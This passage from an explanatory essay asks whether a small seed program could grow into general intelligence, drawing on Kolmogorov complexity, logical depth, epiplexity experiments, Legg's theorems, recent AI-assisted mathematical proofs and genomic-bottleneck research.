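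These problems are tiny, but they illustrate why bootstrapping could make a large difference. Finding a 40-bit program at once means searching about a trillion candidates. If a teacher can split the task into two 20-bit lessons, the learner searches about a million candidates twice. With a good series of lessons, the search times add instead of multiplying, provided that each lesson is within reach of the last. Özkural's program also had help from the start, because it wrote its solutions in Scheme, a high-level programming language. Özkural acknowledges that such a language already contains a good deal of intelligence.

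Another way to reduce the computation required is to give up universality. In 2009 Hutter and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that considers a much narrower class of environments. It learned some simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player cannot see the whole maze. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* keeps more of the generality. It constructs an efficient predictor for every sequence that a fast program can generate, including programs that use random numbers. The result depends on an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a set time. The assumption must be strong, because such a predictor would break modern encryption, which relies on short, fast programs whose output nobody can predict without the key.

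None of this makes human-level intelligence uncomputable, because people fall far short of AIXI's standard. Solomonoff's method would eventually learn to predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, which a short program produces, but a person sees only noise. Similarly, people can compress files without finding the shortest possible description of each one, which is also uncomputable.

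### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) challenges the seed idea more directly. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that cognition is computable, but claims to prove that creating human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something that a person might do in that situation. The engineer must use these examples to find a program A, within some limit on its size, that satisfies

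Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. If ten behaviours out of a thousand are human-like, chance is 1%, and the program has to do only slightly better than that. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer may also fail sometimes, as long as the probability of finding such a program meets the same condition.

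Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that the data contain no errors, that the engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and that a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. That program may also be quick to run, so the only difficulty is finding it. They reason that if the task is intractable under these generous assumptions, the real task must be at least as hard.

Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which gives a set of examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some fast program below a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to find out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to solve it would also give fast ways to solve a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe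 have none.

Now suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. Someone could give it examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, test the resulting program on new examples, repeat this many times, and keep the best-scoring program. If a perfect program exists, at least one attempt will very probably produce a program that scores better than chance. If none exists, no attempt can produce a program that scores noticeably better than chance. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution is supposed to exist, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists either.

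They conclude from this that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because engineers who could make and assemble the pieces quickly would have a fast method for the whole task.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a flaw in the step where the learning method receives the puzzle's examples. The proof assumes the method must work on any examples a computer can generate quickly, but Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

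Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same argument would even imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

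The underlying mistake is to treat the hardest case as the one that matters. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists for formulas whose clauses each contain at most two variables. Showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining it. Human behaviour likewise has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves, which rules out most of the patterns that the proof allows.

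This objection also undermines the argument from generous terms. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data, but harder by requiring success on arbitrary patterns. They limit these to patterns from which a computer can sample quickly, but that still includes patterns whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be practically impossible to reverse.

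A defender of the theorem might argue that some human behaviour is unlearnable, because people can follow algorithms whose outputs are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually follow complicated procedures on paper, where the intermediate steps could serve as training data. Nobody could learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but a machine's failure to do so would hardly count against its general intelligence.

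Guerzhoy's criticism is convincing, although it does not prove that learning human behaviour is tractable. Existing systems give further reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real AI. Almost every random string of letters is a senseless reply to a question, so a language model that often replies sensibly beats chance by a wide margin, at least on questions of ordinary length. Van Rooij and colleagues say that current systems fail to meet even the low standard they set, but their proof supports only the claim that such systems would fail on some artificial patterns.

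*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) restated the theorem without addressing this criticism, and said "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The preprint also said that machine learning will never yield a tractable account of general capacities such as reasoning and planning, but the published version says only that there is no good reason to expect one.

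### Why learning works at all

No method can learn from examples without making assumptions. There are eight possible inputs of three bits each. Suppose a rule labels each one 0 or 1, and a learner sees six of the labels and has to guess the other two. Those two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all four fit what the learner has seen. Whatever it guesses, it will get both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Averaged over every possible rule, it scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learner is better than any other when all possible rules count equally.

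But most of those rules are arbitrary lists of labels, and the world is more orderly. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a cat looks much the same on the left of the picture as on the right. The convolutional network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 has this sort of regularity built into its design. Such built-in assumptions are called an inductive bias. They help with photographs but would be useless if the pixels were scrambled. Solomonoff's weighting is also an inductive bias, in favour of patterns that a short program can produce.

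As Guerzhoy notes, whether learning succeeds therefore depends on facts about our universe, and anyone who claims that a machine could never learn general intelligence needs evidence about those facts. Children are evidence against that claim, because they learn to behave like other people within a few years. If cognition is computable, then at least one tractable way of learning human behaviour exists. But evolution first had to find the starting point from which children learn, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that engineers may never find an inductive bias that works as well.

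None of this refutes the claim that general intelligence is computable, and the examples of brains and children make it likely that running and growing one can both be tractable. The mathematics does rule out a seed that assumes nothing about its world and still learns whatever it encounters with reasonable resources. Engineers would have to build in assumptions that suit the world the seed will learn from, and those may be numerous or very hard to find.

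## Can a short program come to know more than was put into it?

Even with unlimited time, a small seed seems to face a limit on how much it can come to know. Suppose a program f turns a string x into another string, f(x), without randomness or any other input. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant that does not depend on x or f. The inequality holds because running f on x produces f(x), so x and f together describe f(x) completely. A closed program therefore cannot produce anything much more complex than itself.

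Suppose a seed program of one megabyte, or eight million bits, runs on a computer with no connection to the outside world. After 10²⁰ steps, it has filled a petabyte of storage, a billion times its own size, with its conclusions. Anyone could reproduce all of them from the seed and about 80 more bits giving the number of steps. By Kolmogorov's measure, the petabyte therefore holds barely more information than the seed.

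A similar result in Claude Shannon's information theory, the data processing inequality, is that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. If a photograph is too blurry to show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, no program can recover the digit from the photograph alone.

Both theorems are correct, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they seem to imply AlphaZero learned almost nothing when it taught itself chess from the rules alone, although what it learned takes up megabytes. In fact, the theorems allow a seed to gain knowledge in two ways. It can take in information from the world, or it can compute, which makes explicit what was only implicit in its starting point.

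### Taking information in

The inequality limits only a closed program. A one-megabyte seed with a camera that delivers a megabyte per second receives its own size in data every second, and even a very simple program can use data far more complex than itself. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg mentions programs that learn to continue any repeating string. Their designers supply only the idea of repetition. If the repeating block is a billion random bits, such a program will make mistakes at first, but it will eventually learn the whole block from the string and predict every bit correctly.

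A program that receives no input could in principle work out a great deal of arithmetic, but not the height of Mount Everest or the French word for cheese, because neither follows from its code or from logic. A seed can learn such facts only from the world, unless its designers write them in.

The amount of information a seed takes in is still a poor measure of what it knows. Our seed could double its Kolmogorov complexity by recording eight million coin tosses. *Organized Complexity* (2016) describes such information as totally useless, because any other random string would serve just as well. Storing the results of a long calculation, on the other hand, adds almost nothing to the seed's Kolmogorov complexity, so the measure can either overstate or understate what the seed knows.

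### Logical depth

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, yet they determine the result of perfect play from any position. A machine that worked out the result for every position would know things about chess that its designers did not, even though it would add almost nothing to the rules by Kolmogorov's measure. This is because the rules and a short program for exhaustive search already describe the complete table of results.

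The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this kind of work, called logical depth. He first defined the depth of a string as the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because their shortest program just contains the whole string and prints it. The complete chess table would be deep, as far as anyone knows, because the short program that produces it would have to run for an immense time. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) quotes a description of deep objects as containing "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

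The first definition was unstable. Suppose the shortest program for a string is 1,000 bits long and takes a century to run, while a program three bits longer takes a second. The definition makes the string very deep despite the faster program. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Charles Bennett's repair, which adds a significance level, s. Depth at level s is the least time in which any program at most s bits longer than the shortest one can produce the string. At a level of 10 bits, this string has a depth of one second. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett finally preferred a close variant, the least time needed by a program that cannot be shortened by more than s bits.

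Depth obeys what he called a slow growth law. As *Feasible Depth* states it, no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. A closed seed that starts out shallow can therefore become deep only by computing for a long time. A seed that can read can become deep faster, because a book of logarithms or chess endings contains the results of computation that others have already done. Turing's teacher would also save the child machine computation, in addition to telling it facts.

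But depth measures the work needed to compute something, whether or not the result is worth learning. A program might scramble a short key for a century and then print a million digits. If no program of similar length could produce them faster, the digits would be deep, but they would look like noise to anyone who couldn't repeat the century of scrambling. Depth is also uncomputable, because its definition depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

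### Epiplexity

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), a measure that depends on how much computation the learner can do. Let X be data whose exact content is uncertain, such as a page from an unfamiliar book. A learner describes X in two parts: a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of X, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual version. The second part is short if P gave the actual version a high probability. For example, a version with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

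Among all programs that run within a time limit T, the best is the one that makes the expected total as short as possible:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The total has two components:

S(X) = |P*|  and  H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S, the epiplexity, is the length of the best program and represents the structure the learner can find. H, the time-bounded entropy, represents what still looks random to the learner. Making the program 1,000 bits longer is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than 1,000 bits. For a million coin tosses, the best program gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, so S is tiny and H is a million bits. For a string that is certain to be either 0101… or 1010…, S and H are both tiny.

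The time limit removes the barrier. A good pseudorandom number generator stretches a key of perhaps a few hundred bits into a very long string, which by Kolmogorov's measure contains only the information in the key and the generator. But Finzi and colleagues prove that a reasonably fast observer who lacks the key finds almost maximal entropy in the string and almost no structure. So the generator has created information for that observer without any randomness, but all of that information is noise.

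They used elementary cellular automata to test whether a short program can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so eight bits specify a rule and there are only 256 rules.

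Finzi and colleagues filled a row of 64 cells at random, ran a rule for 48 steps and recorded the first and last rows. They repeated this until they had 100 million tokens, the small units of data that language models process, and then trained networks of the same type as language models to predict the last row from the first. They did this for three rules:

| Rule | Progress in training | Apparent randomness (H) | Structure (S) |
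|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Soon reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Slow, but continued with more computation | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's previous value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, because 48 is even, and the original pattern has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network can keep learning more about them.

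The three generating programs differ by at most eight bits and ran for the same number of steps. A seed's length and running time are therefore poor predictors of how much structure it will produce. Somebody who picked a short program at random and ran it for a year might well get the equivalent of rule 15 or rule 30.

Epiplexity can be measured only roughly, because nobody can search through all programs for the best one. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate that program's length from the training of neural networks. If a network's errors keep falling substantially over a long period, it must have learned a lot of structure. Their simpler method typically gives an epiplexity several times higher than their more rigorous one, but the two generally rank data in the same order.

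### Structure that only limited minds need

A second experiment with rule 54 helps explain how eight bits can yield so much to learn. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that had to predict the last row directly with one that could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the network that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. This network had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it one step at a time.

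Knowing the patterns therefore substituted for computation. With enough computing power, a learner needs only the rule, but one that can't simulate every step needs more concepts. Chess players likewise use ideas such as an exposed king or a weak pawn because they can't search every continuation. So for any mind with limited time, a short program can contain far more to know than its length suggests.

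A learner may also need skills that the process behind its data never used. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a small example of this. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table that gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. A network saw the sequence and part of the table. It first learned to use the probabilities it could see, then learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, which the program never had to do.

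Finzi and colleagues have proved much less than these experiments suggest. They show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so this guarantees very little structure. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much epiplexity a short program can add beyond its own length, but they have not proved it.

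High epiplexity also does not guarantee useful knowledge. In one test, researchers trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the final board first. Both formats contain the same information, but predicting moves from the final board is harder, and networks trained that way learned more structure. These networks were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at chess puzzles. A seed's teacher should therefore consider the order of the lessons as well as their content.

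The type of data matters too. Of the samples Finzi and colleagues compared, English text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess games and then small pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel, so most of the megabyte per second from our seed's camera would probably be of little use to it.

### Legg's theorem

No short program can learn everything, even with unlimited time and data. Legg proved this in 2006 for programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. He counts a program as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A program that can learn every computable sequence with Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

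For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the symbols before it. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor with a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A simple predictor must therefore fail on some simple sequence. Our one-megabyte seed would fail on a sequence that a program of little more than one megabyte can generate.

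Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can meet the requirement. It runs every program of up to n bits and predicts with the first one that agrees with the data so far. One number takes up most of the predictor's length, the count of those programs that produce output forever. This count determines how many programs the predictor must wait for, and no short program can calculate it.

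How much this limits a seed depends on whether the world contains such hostile sequences. To produce one, a process has to work out the seed's predictions and then do something else. Weather and grammar do not do this, but a human opponent with a copy of the seed could, so the theorem matters more in competitive settings such as computer security. Even there, the copy's predictions would soon differ from the original's if the original learned from data the opponent could not see.

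Another of Legg's results is more encouraging for small seeds. One short program can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, the short program runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and uses the first one whose output matches those symbols. Sequences that require a complex predictor must therefore be practically impossible to generate, and presumably nothing in everyday life produces them.

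But this program is far too slow to be practical. After 100 symbols, it would need about 10⁶¹ steps to make its next prediction. If the seed has to be fast as well as short, the hostile sequence becomes a problem again, because Legg's proof also works when complexity includes running time. The sequence takes only slightly longer to compute than the seed's own predictions. So a short, fast seed will fail on some sequences that are easy to generate, and its designers have to hope that these are rare in the environment where it will run.

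Legg also proved that for any consistent formal system there is some value of n, probably around 1,000 bits, above which nobody can prove within the system that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He inferred that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which suits Turing's plan to build child machines, teach them and compare the results. But the theorem does not rule out building such a predictor without the proof, and a useful seed does not need to learn every sequence.

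### Can an algorithm do anything new?

A stronger claim would rule out any seed that grows into a general intelligence. *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence* (Mappouras and Rossides, 2025) defines general intelligence as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities". It claims to prove that no algorithm can show a functional capability that was not already present in the initial algorithm, and concludes that no algorithm can be truly creative or, therefore, generally intelligent. The paper allows that an AI model can show existing capabilities, and combinations and permutations of them.

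Whether the claim is true depends on what "already present" means. It is false if a capability counts as present only when the initial program can already use it. The code that trains a translation system contains no French, and the system cannot translate a word until it has learned from examples. Similarly, the untrained network in the eight-symbol experiment could not estimate missing probabilities, and neither could the program that generated its data.

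If a capability instead counts as present whenever the program would eventually gain it from its inputs, the claim is true by definition. But then the claim doesn't limit what a seed could become, just as it doesn't limit a child, whose later knowledge is implicit in its genes and upbringing in the same sense.

The exception for combinations makes the result trivial. Every program is a combination of a Turing machine's few basic operations, so any capability a computer could have is a combination of capabilities that a simple universal machine has from the start. If combinations never count as new, only something uncomputable could count, and the theorem means only that algorithms can't compute the uncomputable.

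To avoid this, Mappouras and Rossides would need a way to tell a creative combination from a mere rearrangement, and they would have to apply it to people too. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, combined wings, a petrol engine and propellers, all of which already existed. The paper also discusses what its result means for the origins of human intelligence, but a theorem about algorithms cannot show that people do more than combine what they have.

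Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He proved that a single procedure can take any program-generated list of computable functions and construct a computable function that is not on it. For example, if the list is f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, g(n) can be defined as fₙ(n) + 1. Then g differs from f₁ at n = 1, from f₂ at n = 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. Ammon calls machines that can do this "creative" and says they can, in a certain sense, compute beyond the limits of any given Turing machine. That last claim is overstated, because the procedure and the program that generates the list together form a Turing machine. But the procedure is a clear case of a short program producing a function that it was not given.

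### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for new results from algorithms because a computer can check them. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. For example, the model proved that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, and disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

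Anthropic's models produced comparable results. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July. In August, as Quanta Magazine reported, he announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Mathematicians had failed for years to determine whether it does.

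Mappouras and Rossides could reply that each proof only combines known rules of inference. That is true of a Lean proof, but also of every correct proof by a human mathematician, so refusing to count such combinations as innovation would mean that nobody has ever innovated in mathematics. If they do count, algorithms have now innovated repeatedly, and their work has opened up new possibilities for other people, as the definition requires. OpenAI lists five later papers that followed from the unit-distance result, including one on the minimum time a computer needs to find the two points farthest apart in a set.

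The most striking case is Alpöge and Claude's proof, in November 2026, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the day after its release. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable.

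Even a proof of this length can contain very little information by Kolmogorov's measure. A program could generate every possible Lean file, shortest first, and stop when a proof-checker accepts one as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The program would consist of the checker, a statement of the hypothesis and a few lines of code. Since a proof exists, the program would eventually find one without any information from the world, though it would run for far longer than the age of the universe.

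Alpöge and Claude searched differently. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and steered the search towards a setting where two ideas could perhaps be combined, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude had also learned from a large body of human mathematics beforehand. The proof is therefore strong evidence that algorithms can discover what nobody knew, but weak evidence about how much a short program could discover without first learning from people.

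## How small is the human seed?

People are the main evidence that a small start can grow into vast knowledge. The human genome, the DNA a person inherits, has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, but the two are so similar that the second adds little information.

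A complete wiring diagram of the brain would contain about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Specifying where one connection leads means picking one of 10¹¹ neurons, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. All the connections together take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or roughly 460 terabytes, without recording their strengths.

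Some animals' genomes have room for a full list of neural connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) calculates that a table of every possible connection between them needs about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The human genome has no room for such a list, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which can produce a grid of any size, just as Turing's six rules can add numbers of any size.

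The comparison with 460 terabytes also overstates how much information genes must specify. That figure describes one particular adult brain, which experience helped to shape. Identical twins have the same genome but different wiring, and both can think. Genes only need to specify a suitable kind of brain, which takes much less information than specifying one exact brain.

### How much of the genome is about the brain?

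The genome also builds livers and fingernails, so the part that matters for intelligence must be smaller than 775 megabytes. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the physicist Eric Baum's estimate that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, repeats a far lower figure, which Berglas worked out in 2008:

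| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| The whole genome (3 billion base pairs) | 715 megabytes |
| The 1.5% that codes for proteins | 11 megabytes |
| The 10% of that which may affect intelligence | 1.1 megabytes |
| The 1% of that which differs between people and chimpanzees | 11 kilobytes |

Franz grants that Berglas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but hardly more, and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared with modern software.

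The eleven kilobytes from the last step of this calculation would be the size of the edit that turns a chimpanzee's genome into a human one, not the size of the whole seed. A chimpanzee can already see, climb, remember and plan, so the seed would also need whatever gives chimpanzees those abilities.

The other steps are also uncertain, and only the upper limit is firm. The 10% is a guess. Most human genes are active in the brain, and many also do something elsewhere in the body, so nobody can cleanly separate the DNA for intelligence from the rest. The 1.5% omits the DNA that controls when and where genes switch on, which probably matters a great deal for the brain's wiring. Berglas mentions that about 5% of the non-gene DNA differs between people and chimpanzees, which comes to about 35 megabytes. If only a hundredth of those differences affected the brain, they would add some 350 kilobytes,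 more than thirty times his total. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the human genome, or almost 80 megabytes, but that includes DNA for the whole body.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". Evolved brain wiring can reach the next generation only through the genome, and Zador argues that a lot of it does. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Genes also prepare animals to learn particular things. A young rat forms a mental map the first time it leaves the nest, and human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. A small seed can therefore contain a lot of innate structure,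 and Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook with lots of blank sheets is misleading.

Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful. A small genome has no room for a separate solution to every problem, so evolution has to favour wiring rules that work for many. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing, for example, have quite similar circuits. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so ours didn't have to be so small. This is weak evidence that a small genome is an advantage, though, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences.

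Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested the idea with two neural networks. The larger one, the p-network (for "phenotype"), performs a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. The smaller one, the g-network (for "genomic"), generates the p-network's connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of bits. Given the labels of two neurons, the g-network outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it for every pair produces the whole p-network. Training went in rounds:

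1. Train the p-network briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's connection strengths.
3. Give the p-network the strengths that the g-network produces, and return to step 1.

After 500 rounds on the digits, a g-network with 1,973 parameters (adjustable numbers) could generate a p-network with 636,010. The researchers then measured how well generated networks performed before any training. A network with random connections would score 10% on either task.

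| Task | Compression | Score before learning | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, generated networks played almost as well as trained ones even at about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, ordinary training often produced odd solutions such as tumbling or sliding on its back. A network generated at 4.9-fold compression ran normally from the first attempt. With gravity 50% stronger, it ran badly at first but adapted much faster than a direct copy of a trained network.

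These networks started out skilled, but they did not clearly learn better. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A g-network trained on digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognizing clothes. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better, matching a direct copy of the trained network while passing on 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first two layers were transferred, the compressed version worked better than the direct copy. Compression can therefore sometimes extract something general.

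The experiment is also far from reproducing a brain. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, puts the compression from cortex to genome at 400,000-fold and says that technology cannot yet match it. The experiment differs from evolution too, because the g-network learns from connections that the p-network acquired in training, as if children inherited their parents' memories. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

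Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed that feature. They trained the networks, selected those that then performed best, and bred the next generation from the connections those parents had *before* training. In a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks started no better than an untrained one. But in a task of learning the attributes of plants and animals, networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 passes through the data, while unevolved networks needed 1,597. This is closer to what a seed needs, because evolution had improved the ability to learn and not the initial skill. However, the journal eLife rated the evidence incomplete, and the networks inherited every connection directly, so a bottleneck cannot explain the improvement.

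Other recent work tests how much a small generator can specify. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of one module and used a g-network to generate the connections between them. One task was to report whether the number of 1s among the last few bits was odd or even. Longer memory required more modules, but the number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant. They tried only two memory tasks. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) has generator networks alter copies of themselves, and its evolutionary loop doesn't use gradient descent, the usual training method. These experiments make it more plausible that compact rules can specify useful circuits, but nobody has yet compressed anything like a general learner.

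### What the byte count leaves out

*The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a generative model of the organism, but a genome does nothing without something to run it. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and a genome runs on a fertilized egg, which is already full of working proteins and membranes. That egg came from another living cell, in an unbroken line going back billions of years.

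Human development also depends heavily on physics. A gene specifies the order of the parts in a protein chain, but physical forces fold the chain into shape. Growing nerve fibres follow chemical trails that form as molecules spread. Engineers who copied the genome into a file would have to reproduce these processes in software. They could simulate the chemistry from basic laws, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or write shortcuts, which would make the program longer. But they could leave out whatever the genome contains for digestion or fighting infection. So 775 megabytes limits what people inherit in their DNA, but an equivalent computer program could be longer or shorter.

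The body also matters after birth. A child uses its hands to test what it sees, and learns what to care about from hunger and pain. The genome contains the instructions for building that body, so the byte count partly accounts for it, but designers who want a seed to learn as a child does would have to provide a substitute for the body.

### What evolution spent on the search

Short programs can take a great deal of computation to find. In *What is Thought?*, Baum argues that evolution did most of the computation behind a human mind and produced a compact program in the DNA. In his view, thought is so general because this program is compact.

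The reasoning rests on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Suppose a program has to answer m yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. It gets them all right with probability 2^(−m). There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most 2^(n−m). If a 100-bit program answers 200 questions correctly, it has almost certainly captured a real pattern and will probably do well on further questions of the same kind. Baum applies this argument to a genome that evolution tested on a vast number of creatures.

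According to Palermo, Baum very roughly estimated that 10³⁵ creatures lived and died in the evolution of humans. Trying every string of bits in order of length, that many trials would cover strings of up to about 115 bits, far short of 80 million. Evolution instead keeps what works and changes it a little at a time. Baum imagines a method that finds the best n-bit program after n⁴ trials. For 80 million bits, it would need about 4 × 10³¹ trials, far fewer than 10³⁵.

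Nobody has shown that evolution is this efficient, and Palermo points out that evolution has no fixed data to reproduce and no single fittest organism to find. But Baum gives a good reason why it could have been far more efficient than blind search. Once there was a gene that in effect meant "build an eye here", evolution could try new arrangements of whole eyes instead of changing single letters of DNA.

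In 2020, as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation evolution took to produce humans. Cotra assumed that the average animal in our ancestry was about as simple as a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs some 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists another of Cotra's benchmarks, the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ per second. On these figures, finding the human starting point took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as growing one adult from it.

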